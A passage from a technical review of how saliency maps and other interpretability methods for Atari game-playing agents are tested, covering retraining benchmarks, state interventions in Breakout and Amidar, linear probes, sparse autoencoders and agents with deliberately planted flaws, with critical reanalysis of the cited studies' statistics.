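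When Hooker and colleagues hid 90% of the pixels at random, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the first drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance. In this retraining test, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

For an Atari agent, retraining raises problems that do not arise with photographs.

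- **There is no fixed set of images.** An agent collects its own frames as it plays, and a retrained agent would play differently and reach different states.
- **Every training frame needs a map.** At three seconds each, maps for ten million frames would take almost a year on one machine.
- **Hidden pixels can give away what they hide.** If a method always covers the ball with a grey patch, the new agent can track the patch instead.
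- **The new agent may learn another strategy.** A drop in its score could also come from chance differences between training runs, so the researcher would have to train several agents for every condition.

A workable compromise might be to record one agent's play, hide pixels in the recorded frames and train new networks to predict the agent's actions from the altered frames. This would test whether the hidden pixels contain information about the agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for classifiers, since the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. The test also judges a saliency method as a whole, not a single map, which is one reason Tomsett and colleagues left it out. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the blurriness of the maps also biases the test's results.

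### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers a shared set of environments, saliency methods and scores for explaining agents. Only two of its six environments are Atari games, Breakout and Pong, both played by DQN agents. In the other four, which include a commercial basketball game, the agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image.

Four scores measure faithfulness. AIM is the share of decisions that stay the same when the most important pixels are set to zero, so low values are good. AUM is the same share when the least important pixels are set to zero, so high values are good. PGI and PGU add a little noise to the most and least important pixels, respectively, and measure how much the output changes. A fifth score, RIS, measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly.

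Xiong and colleagues compared five methods on the games. Three use gradients: Integrated Gradients and two approximations of Shapley values, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. The other two are SARFA and the blur method.

| Method | Breakout AIM | Breakout AUM | Pong AIM | Pong AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 0.128 | 0.169 |
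| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| Blur method | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.148 | 0.150 |

They conclude that gradient methods are much more faithful than perturbation methods. The Pong results hardly support this, because hiding the most important pixels had nearly the same effect as hiding the least important ones for every method. An agent choosing at random among Pong's six actions would repeat its original decision about 17% of the time, and all the Pong scores are close to or below that. Pong's background is brown, so painting it black changes the frame drastically and probably disrupts the agent whichever pixels are hidden first.

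The gradient methods clearly lead on Breakout, but the test may favour them. Integrated Gradients normally gives black pixels a score of zero, so it ranks Breakout's black background last. AUM then paints the background black, which changes nothing. Xiong and colleagues also scored each map twice, once ranking pixels by signed importance and once by absolute size, and kept the better result. SARFA and the blur method produce only positive values, so they gained nothing from the second ranking.

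XRL-Bench does not use random maps as a baseline for the games, and it does not separate the advantage from the Q-value. It also leaves out the other three games that Huber and colleagues used. It is a convenient set of tools, but it does not establish which maps are faithful for Atari.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, says that the result depends on the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them and which output is chosen. All three choices also affect tests on Atari agents.

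*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, which makes it harder for a method to score well by matching one colour. But an average can hide how much a method's score depends on the replacement. If we average Huber and colleagues' black and noise scores for Q-values on Ms. Pac-Man, black occlusion gets 1.81 and grey occlusion 1.65. The two methods then look about equally good, although each beat the random maps with only one of the two replacements.

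*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test for agents in which researchers remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. Measured performance includes later consequences, which a single Q-value on an altered frame can only estimate. But an agent that plays a whole game with parts of the screen hidden is in unfamiliar conditions throughout, so researchers would need to compare it with an agent that has the same number of randomly chosen pixels hidden.

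*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) studies teams of agents whose connections form a graph, and each explanation is a part of that graph. Delta fidelity is the change in the output when that part is removed, minus the change when only that part remains, averaged over all the time steps of several episodes. The same score would work for Atari frames, but the evaluator would still have to choose what to put in place of the hidden pixels.

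Some recent papers on Atari use "fidelity" for something else. *ReShap* and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) train a simple model to imitate the agent and report

F = (1/|S|) Σₛ 1{π_simple(s) = π_agent(s)}

which is the share of states s in the set S where the two choose the same action. A high share shows that the simple model imitates the agent well, but it could do so using different parts of the frame. The share also depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is. If an agent stays still in 70% of states, a model that always stays still scores 70%.

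## Testing explanations against the game's known state

Hiding pixels produces frames that the game would never display, which makes the agent's outputs hard to interpret. State interventions avoid this problem because the researcher changes the game's state and the game renders the new frame. The state also provides labels, such as object positions, that researchers can look for in the network's activations.

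### Claims drawn from maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about game-playing agents, with 46 claims in total. In every claim, researchers treated the bright areas of the map as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 claims they also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but they gave further evidence for only three. Nobody had tested any of the 21 claims based on gradient maps or the nine based on attention maps.

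Two of the tested claims came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it knew. The agent left the pellet alone and repeated its usual moves. In Space Invaders, their agent always started shooting from the left. When they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, it still started from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues made the third claim, about the suffocating Seaquest agent, and checked it by watching the agent play. That claim rests on synthesised images rather than saliency maps, so the survey's count of three is slightly too high.

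Some claims could not be tested as their authors had worded them. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that an agent had not misunderstood something. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

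X is a set of things a person would name, such as bricks or enemies. R is something the network computes from the pixels, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. The claim about the diver could be written as "divers are salient ⟹ the agent has learned a representation that does not separate divers from enemies, resulting in equal fire at both". A researcher could then replace divers with enemies in the same positions and count the shots.

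### Three kinds of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change.

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Blurring a patch of the frame |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the bricks in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

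Most saliency methods use distortions. In causal research, a "fat-hand" intervention is one too clumsy to change only one thing. Whether an intervention preserves semantics depends on the concept. For example, mirroring the bricks preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the left".

They changed the state with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set every part of the state and read the position of every object. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, made gradient, blur and object maps for the altered states, and measured an object's saliency as the average brightness of the map in a box around the object.

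### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top bricks and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel locations to be bright in their maps from early in the game, but the value map was fairly dark at first. Then, within 20 frames, the far left of the wall lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

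Atrey and colleagues tested a more specific claim, written in their template, that salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Greydanus and colleagues had not claimed this, and said it was unclear how such agents represent tunnelling.

If the claim is right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues took a frame whose map was bright at the tunnel and mirrored the bricks, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The bright area did not follow the tunnel in either case. When they shifted the bricks sideways by various distances, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle's position on the right might have explained this, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left. Saliency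 still depended on the tunnel's position, and they concluded that location had confounded the apparent link between tunnels and saliency.

This is good evidence that the agent had not learned a general concept of a tunnel that works anywhere on the screen, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. A convolutional filter responds to a gap in the bricks the same way wherever the gap is, but the fully connected layer that follows has separate weights for every position, so the network has to learn about tunnels on the left and right separately. An agent that nearly always digs on one side sees few tunnels on the other to learn from. A faithful map of such an agent would change when the tunnel moved, as these maps did. The person who interpreted the original map as showing a tunnel would have been wrong only in not specifying the side.

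The test also has limits. The bricks in Breakout always occupy the same columns, so a shifted wall is unfamiliar to the agent. Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in this case and did not report whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel, which leaves the behaviour in their template untested. One could test it by starting many games from each altered state and counting how often the ball enters the tunnel. Their agent also has no memory beyond the frames it receives, while Greydanus and colleagues' agent has a recurrent memory, so the result doesn't show that the earlier account was wrong about that agent.

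### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player must walk every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. The maps were almost always bright on the player but often just as bright on the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might use the score to track how far it has got through a sequence of moves. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves will reach each score at the same point, and it could learn which move to make at each score.

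They changed the displayed score in four ways.

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 points at every step.

The agent collected less reward, usually because it died earlier, though the size of the drop varied between interventions. The saliency of the score stayed close to normal throughout. Over 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for the object maps. The paper's text describes only one of these four correlations as significant, but three are significant by the p-values in its appendix. This discrepancy matters little, because even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variance,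 and successive steps of a game are far from independent. Atrey and colleagues also froze the reward and set the saliency to zero whenever an agent died, so a death changes both numbers together, which could produce some correlation by itself.

They conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps went with very different rewards. But we would also expect this from a faithful map of an agent that relies on the score. Saliency measures how strongly the output depends on the display, and a driver who relies on a speedometer relies on it just as much when it is broken. The lower rewards arguably support the maps, because the agent played worse when only the score had changed. This drop also shows that the score affected play, unlike patch B in the earlier worked example, which the blur formula marked although it had no effect on the move.

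None of this shows that the agent used the score to track where it was in its usual game. The altered scores created combinations of score and board that it had never seen, and their unfamiliarity alone might have disrupted its play. A more specific test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to show the agent the score from an earlier point in that game. If it does use the score this way, it should tend to repeat the move it made at that point.

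### Moving the enemies in Amidar

In the maps, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues turned this into the claim that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. They recorded 1,000 frames of play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured the correlation again. If the claim is right, the correlations should be negative. The table combines their object-map results with the blur-map results from their appendix.

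| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience during normal play, but their results do not fully support this. In the object maps, enemy 4 was clearly more salient when it was close (r = −0.275, with a p-value far below any usual threshold), and enemy 3 was slightly less salient when it was close. The correlation of −0.298 reported for enemy 2 does not match its p-value of 0.35 and is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would match. In the blur maps, all five enemies were more salient when close, and every correlation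 was highly significant. So the people watching the maps had noticed a real pattern, at least in the blur maps.

The correlations mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that distance itself was not the cause. In the blur maps, the correlations may have arisen because the player is nearly always salient and blurring a nearby enemy also blurs part of the player. This overlap would not explain the correlation for enemy 4 in the object maps. Perhaps that enemy tended to be close when the agent had an important choice to make.

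However, the second experiment was fairly weak. The reported correlations and p-values imply only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5, so a true correlation of 0.15 in either direction could easily have been missed. The researchers also moved only enemies that were already salient, which narrowed the range of saliency and tends to weaken any correlation. Enemy 1 had the most measurements, and in the blur maps it had a small correlation in the expected direction (−0.126, p = 0.01), although one such result among ten could be chance. For the gradient maps, the paper reports a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly zero for every enemy. A regression with zero slope cannot have a p-value of zero, so these entries probably mean there was no variation to analyse.

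### Whether maps are only exploratory

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not for explaining. This is sound advice, because two of their three explanations looked reasonable on the maps but failed when they changed the game, and the third, about the score, remains unproven. But the failures came mainly from how the maps were interpreted. The experiments did not test whether the maps showed the pixels that the outputs depended on, so they give little reason to think the maps were wrong about that. The evidence also comes from only two games and one learning algorithm. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary and say that their contribution is the method.

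The best case for the maps is that they lead researchers to facts they would otherwise have missed and can then check without them. Greydanus and colleagues studied partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that kept running into ghosts. The agents' maps were bright along the corridors but dark on the ghosts and on Ms. Pac-Man. This led the researchers to examine the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had little direct reason to learn about ghosts. Anyone can verify that reward without trusting the map. The maps also revealed shortcuts that the researchers had planted, which is stronger evidence because they knew the answer in advance.

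They made a bolder claim from their Pong map. When they watched the agent without maps, they thought it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. Because the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, they concluded that it had instead learned a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent. This claim is easy to test by changing the state, for instance by moving the opponent's paddle at the start of a rally, but they did not report such a test.

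### Altered versions of whole games

HackAtari is a collection of Atari games with altered appearances or rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used it to test trained agents on simpler versions of their games. An agent that understood the original game should do at least as well on an easier version. If its score drops, it was probably relying on something that the simplification removed.

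*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels, either as masks that show where each object is or as lists of object properties. These agents coped better with visual changes, but changes to the game's dynamics still revealed shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) compared six kinds of input and found that information about the objects alone was enough for an agent to play well. So a map can correctly show that an agent attends only to the right objects, even if the agent uses those objects in a way that fails when the game changes.

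In Pong, the computer opponent tries to keep its paddle level with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* identifies reliance on the opponent's position as the flaw in its 37-parameter agent, and credits Delfosse and colleagues with finding it in 2024. A map that was bright on the ball and both paddles would look sensible to most viewers. But if a researcher stopped the opponent's paddle while the ball was in flight, an agent that tracks the ball would return it, while one that relies on the opponent might miss.

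### Labels from the console's memory

State interventions test what an agent does, but researchers need labels for many frames to find out what its network encodes. The console's memory can supply these labels. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand and colleagues (2019) worked out which of the 128 bytes of memory hold which variables, such as the position of an object or the room the player is in. They verified important variables for 22 games and released the labels as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI). AtariARI labels 6 variables for Pong, 10 for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders.

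OCAtari is another source of labels. According to *Frog Soup* (2025), it lists the main objects in a frame, with the category, position, width and height of each. In Frogger, the list omits the boundary between road and river, the home bases, the remaining lives, the time bar and the score. With gaps like these, a researcher who used only the listed objects could not have discovered that the Amidar agent depended on the displayed score.

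The labels also follow how the programmers divided up the game, which may not match how the network does. For example, a tunnel in Breakout is a pattern of missing bricks spread over several bytes, so a researcher has to decide exactly what counts as a tunnel before looking for one.

### Linear probes

Anand and colleagues used the labels to train linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one variable from the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. If h is the list of activations in a layer, the probe computes

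scores = Wh + b

with one score for each possible value of the variable, and predicts the value with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b. Researchers keep the probe linear so that it can't do much computation of its own. If it succeeds, the information must already be in the layer in a simple form.

To grade the probes, Anand and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

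F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an enemy is on the screen in 100 of 1,000 frames, and a probe predicts one in 120 frames, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 score is 0.82. A probe that never predicted an enemy would have 90% accuracy but zero recall, so F1 is a better measure than accuracy for rare events.

A high score shows that someone could read the variable from the layer, but not that the agent does. A little algebra makes the gap clear. A DQN computes its Q-values from 512 hidden units as q = W_out h + b_out, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so W_out has at most 18 rows. There must then be at least 494 independent directions u for which

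W_out (h + cu) = W_out h

whatever the number c. Moving the activations along any of these directions leaves every Q-value unchanged. A probe can read from all 512 dimensions, so it might find the ball's position in a direction that has no influence on the agent's choice.

The probe might also be detecting something correlated with the variable instead of the variable itself. In Pong, a probe could predict the ball's height quite well from the position of the opponent's paddle. Testing the probe on altered states in which the ball and paddle are far apart would reveal this.

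A high probe score also doesn't show that training produced the information. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Pong agents whose three convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so that only the later layers could learn. The best agent averaged 18.7 out of 21, so the random layers must have passed on enough information about the ball and paddles for expert play. A fair probe test would include an untrained network as a control, as in the randomisation check.

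### Switching features off

Researchers can test whether the agent uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a study of language models, describes the usual ways to do this. Ablation sets the feature to zero or to its average value. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Patching copies the feature's value from another input. To use patching in Breakout, a researcher could take a frame with the ball on the right, patch in the value of a supposed ball feature from a frame with the ball on the left, and see whether the agent moves left. Hilton and colleagues used ablation when they removed the saw direction from their CoinRun agent.

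The paper points out that people find features by looking for correlations in ordinary data, but then use them for interventions. Two networks can respond identically to all ordinary data and still respond differently when someone pushes a feature outside its usual range, so a feature that scores well in the search may do little when a researcher changes it.

Norton applied ablation to Atari agents by switching off the active neurons in the layer of 64 after the random convolutions. A neuron counted as active if its average activation was above 0.01. Three Pong agents trained in the same way had 5, 7 and 11 active neurons and average scores of 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. Without those neurons, all three scores fell to −21, the lowest possible. Breakout agents of the same type had 17 to 26 active neurons, and their average score fell to about 2 without them.

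Norton takes this to show that the active neurons carry all the information the agent needs. The test is not very demanding, because the other neurons are close to zero almost all the time. Switching off the active ones therefore silences nearly the whole layer, and no agent could play well after that. In ordinary agents, with trained convolutions, all 64 neurons were active in the matching Pong runs, so the ablation removed the entire layer and the drop to −21 shows only that the agent needs the layer. It is more interesting that the agents with random convolutions used so few neurons, though Norton had three comparable Pong agents and calls the link between neurons and score suggestive.

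An ablation would be more informative if researchers switched off one feature and predicted the particular failure that should result. If a neuron encodes the opponent's position, removing it should do far more harm to a Pong agent that relies on the opponent than to one that tracks the ball. Removing an equally active but unrelated feature would be a useful control, since almost any damage might lower the score.

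Single neurons may be the wrong units for such tests in ordinary agents. Norton also measured how many directions the activations really vary in, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance of the activations along one of the main directions in which they vary. If the variance is spread evenly over n directions, the ratio is n. In trained agents it ranged from about 11 to about 31 although all 64 neurons were active, so many neurons vary together. This makes it more natural to look for features in mixtures of neurons.

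### Sparse autoencoders on Atari agents

Sparse autoencoders, which the section on synthesised images introduced, search for such mixtures automatically. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied them to 24 DQN agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. Each autoencoder turns 512 activations h into 2,048 feature values f and then rebuilds the activations:

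f = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Df + b

E is the encoder, D is the decoder and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the 50 highest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. DuPlessie trained the autoencoders on 20,000 games per agent, then judged features by hand by looking at which frames activated them and how the features affected the agent's choice.

Feature 748 was active in 7.97% of frames, most strongly when Ms. Pac-Man was leaving the bottom right corner after picking up a power-up. It discouraged moves down or to the right and encouraged moves up or to the left. This makes sense because by then the agent has collected many of the points on the right. Feature 63, active in 0.56% of frames, usually encouraged the agent to continue towards the power-up in the top right corner, but sometimes seemed to steer it towards a ghost it could eat. DuPlessie counts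 this as a failure of the autoencoder, which should have separated the two situations.

In an earlier version of the work, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, the autoencoder read the last hidden layer. The effect of a feature on the Q-values is then easy to calculate exactly. If feature j has direction dⱼ and value fⱼ, removing it changes the Q-value of action a by

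Δqₐ = −fⱼ (wₐ · dⱼ)

where wₐ holds the output weights for that action. The effect on the different actions is always in the same proportions and grows with fⱼ. Feature 55 in that version was active when Ms. Pac-Man travelled left along the bottom of the screen, and it discouraged her from turning back. Unlike a probe's direction, this one demonstrably reaches the output.

The labels for these features are still only one person's opinion, based on a selection of frames. The console's memory would allow a stricter test. For feature 748, a researcher could mark every frame in which Ms. Pac-Man is leaving the bottom right corner with a power-up active, then compute the feature's precision and recall. A state intervention could then put her in the same corner without a power-up. If the feature stays just as active, it encodes the corner, and the power-up was present only because of how the agent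 plays. DuPlessie did not run these tests or report how the agents' scores changed when they played without a feature.

Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in 2,500 games. The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, and this number accounted for about a third of the variation in score. DuPlessie suggests that it might reflect the true number of features needed for the game. The ICML paper *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a more mundane explanation. In many networks, a few dimensions of the activations are large for every input, so most of the autoencoder's features are already stuck inactive when training begins. DuPlessie did not measure such outliers, so it is too early to treat the number of live features as a fact about Ms. Pac-Man.

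### Features scored against known states

Other studies of games have compared features with the true state. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compares single channels, sparse autoencoder features and linear probes in agents that play a box-pushing puzzle game, scoring them by precision, recall and F1. Probes that could read every channel did about as well as the best single channels, so the features were already in separate channels and a more elaborate method had little to add. It is therefore worth scoring single channels before training an autoencoder. Another probe predicted the direction boxes would move 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

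In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on language models that play chess and Othello. They chose a layer from which linear probes could accurately read many properties of the board. If the autoencoder has no feature for one of these properties, it has therefore missed information that the network contains. Testing with probes before training an autoencoder would also suit Atari. Atari would be harder, though, because a board has a fixed number of squares with a few possible contents, whereas a screen contains moving objects whose speed may also matter to the agent's decisions.

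A high score against known concepts can also come partly from how the features were trained. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* additionally trains its autoencoder to predict the agent's action from the features. Some of the concepts it then scores, such as the selected shape, are part of that action, so the training favours features that match them. Separate concepts about the state of the game would make a more independent test.

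*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) guards against a similar circularity in work on robots. It picks out key moments from the robot's movements, without using the autoencoder, and proposes features that go with those moments. It then changes the features while the robot carries out its task and measures how often the robot succeeds. An Atari version could take events from the game's memory, such as the ball touching the paddle in Breakout, find features that become active just before them, and remove those features during play. If the agent then missed the ball but otherwise moved normally, this would be much better evidence for a feature's label than a set of similar-looking frames.

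## Agents with a fault planted on purpose

State interventions require researchers to guess what an agent uses before they can test it. They can avoid guessing by building a flaw into an agent, so that they know part of the right explanation in advance. Suppose one Breakout agent learns to rely on a marker in the corner of the screen, while a second agent trains in the same way with a marker that means nothing. A faithful saliency map should highlight the marker for the first agent but not for the second.

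The planted flaw has to control the agent's behaviour, which training alone does not guarantee. The flawed agent should also play about as well as the unflawed one, because otherwise viewers could tell them apart without the visualisations.

### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. They lit the pixel that stood for the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take, then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. These agents could do well by using the hint and ignoring the game, so the researchers called them overfit. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself.

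Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above the human level. The researchers could not tell overfit agents from control agents by watching them play, but saliency maps made with the blur method differed clearly between the two groups in all three games tested.

The control agents make this a better test. An edge detector would highlight the hint pixels in every frame because they are small marks with sharp edges, but it would do so for both kinds of agent. Only a method that takes account of the agent could produce different maps for the two.

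The test is still easy to pass. A single lit pixel reveals the expert's action, so the hints should account for most of an overfit agent's output, and blurring them removes that information. A method could pass and still fail on an agent that relies a little on each of several objects. Greydanus and colleagues also did not report changing the hints to see whether the agent's actions changed to match, which would have confirmed that it had learned to rely on them. In some frames, the maps of overfit agents marked the ball as well as the hints. Without the results of that check, we cannot tell whether the agents used both or the maps were partly wrong.

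They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout and answered questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy.

| What the students watched | Control agent | Overfit agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
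| Plain videos | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Videos with saliency maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. But the same students had seen the plain videos first, so some may have changed their answer because they had watched the agents twice, or because they took the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. There was no comparison group that watched the plain videos twice, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the maps.

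The paper also gives only totals, not how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away from it, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.016 in a sign test). If ten switched to it and three switched away, the evidence is much weaker (p = 0.09).

The students' comments suggest that the maps did matter, since they generally said they changed their minds after seeing that the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots". The students also answered a question about what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. After watching the plain videos, 67.7% said the overfit agent used the ball. With the maps, the same percentage chose the hint pixels. The question was multiple-choice, so the hint pixels were presumably among the options, which would have drawn attention to them. With the maps, 21 students chose the hint pixels but only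 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three recognised the shortcut without concluding that the control agent was more robust.

### A Space Invaders agent that cannot see its own ship

Researchers can also plant a flaw by hiding something from the agent. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* to test counterfactual states, which are frames altered just enough to change the agent's action.

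1. An encoder compresses the frame s into a code E(s) of 16 numbers. A second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The code should then describe the scene without whatever goes with the choice of action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from E(s) and the agent's action probabilities.
3. To alter a frame, the program starts from z₀, a compressed version of the agent's last hidden layer for that frame. It searches for a nearby point that makes the new action a′ likely:

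z* = arg min ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

4. The generator draws a new frame from the old code E(s) and the action probabilities at z*.

Here π(z, a′) is the probability of a′ at the point z. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely.

Olson and colleagues tried several flaws before choosing one. An agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers, so viewers would have noticed either flaw. Hiding the barriers had no effect because the agent learned where they were, and an agent that could not see the enemies never learned to play well. They finally hid the agent's own ship. This agent needed 160 million game steps of training, but its average score nearly matched a normal agent's.

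Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning took part, in two groups of 30. Everyone played Space Invaders for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied ten altered frames from each agent, noted which objects the agent seemed to attend to, saw a chart of their own notes and answered the same questions again.

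One group saw counterfactual states, and the other saw real frames in which the agent had chosen a different action. These frames were picked from 25 million recorded ones because the agent's activations were most similar.

| Group | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Exact flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

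This design is stronger than the hint-pixel survey because the two groups can be compared after seeing their pictures. A difference of 27 to 14 would be very unlikely by chance (p is about 0.0003). The rise from 17 to 27 within one group is less certain, since nobody answered a second time without seeing pictures. The paper reports a p-value of 10⁻⁹ for that rise, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.004, and the test assumes two separate sets of people. One passage also says both methods helped people identify the flawed agent, but the paper's table shows a fall for the group that saw real frames.

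Nobody in either group had named the exact flaw from the videos alone. Random guesses at both answers would be right one time in eight, so seven or eight of the 60 should have been right by luck. The videos seem to have made people less likely to suspect the ship, perhaps because an agent that dodges bullets looks as if it knows where it is.

### What gave the flaw away

The flawed agent's ship never moved in any of its counterfactual states. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), including Olson, point out that this makes the task fairly simple, because people only had to notice that one object stayed the same while others changed. They did not need to understand how the agent used the objects it could see. The team considers it more natural to create different agents by giving them different goals.

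The ship probably stayed still because of how the generator learns. If an object's position helps to predict the agent's action, the encoder has to remove that position from the code. The generator then has to infer it from the action probabilities, so changing those probabilities moves the object. A position that doesn't help to predict the action can stay in the code, and the generator will redraw the object in the same place. The method thus relies on correlations in the recorded play, so it might also move an object that the agent ignores if the object's position happens to correlate with the agent's actions.

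The training never directly requires the altered frame to produce the new action, and *GANterfactual-RL* reports that the method does not seem to change the agent's decision correctly. The pictures may therefore have helped people find the flaw even though they do not reliably show frames in which the agent would act differently. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of usefulness but only weak evidence of faithfulness.

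For the flawed agent, Olson and colleagues also doubled the weight on removing action-related information from the code, from their usual 50 to 100, so that the pictures would contain visible changes. A tester who did not know which agent was flawed could not have made that choice. But a program selected the frames for the study, so the researchers did not pick the most revealing ones by hand.

Hiding an object provides some firm ground truth. If a mask always covers the ship's pixels, they cannot affect the agent's output, so a faithful saliency map must score them zero. With hint pixels, we can only presume that the agent uses them. However, a perturbation method could hardly fail the ship test, because altering pixels behind a mask does not change the output. The test is harder for methods that generate new frames, such as Olson and colleagues' own.

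### Bugs planted in image classifiers

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to see than one nobody has thought of. Hint pixels look like nothing else in the game and appear in every frame. The Space Invaders participants knew that one agent had a sensor fault and chose from four possible objects. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that showing people only examples that contain the bug can make explanations seem more useful than they are. In real debugging, someone has to find those examples first. Frames with a full oxygen meter, for instance, would reveal little about the fault in the Seaquest agent that neglected its oxygen.

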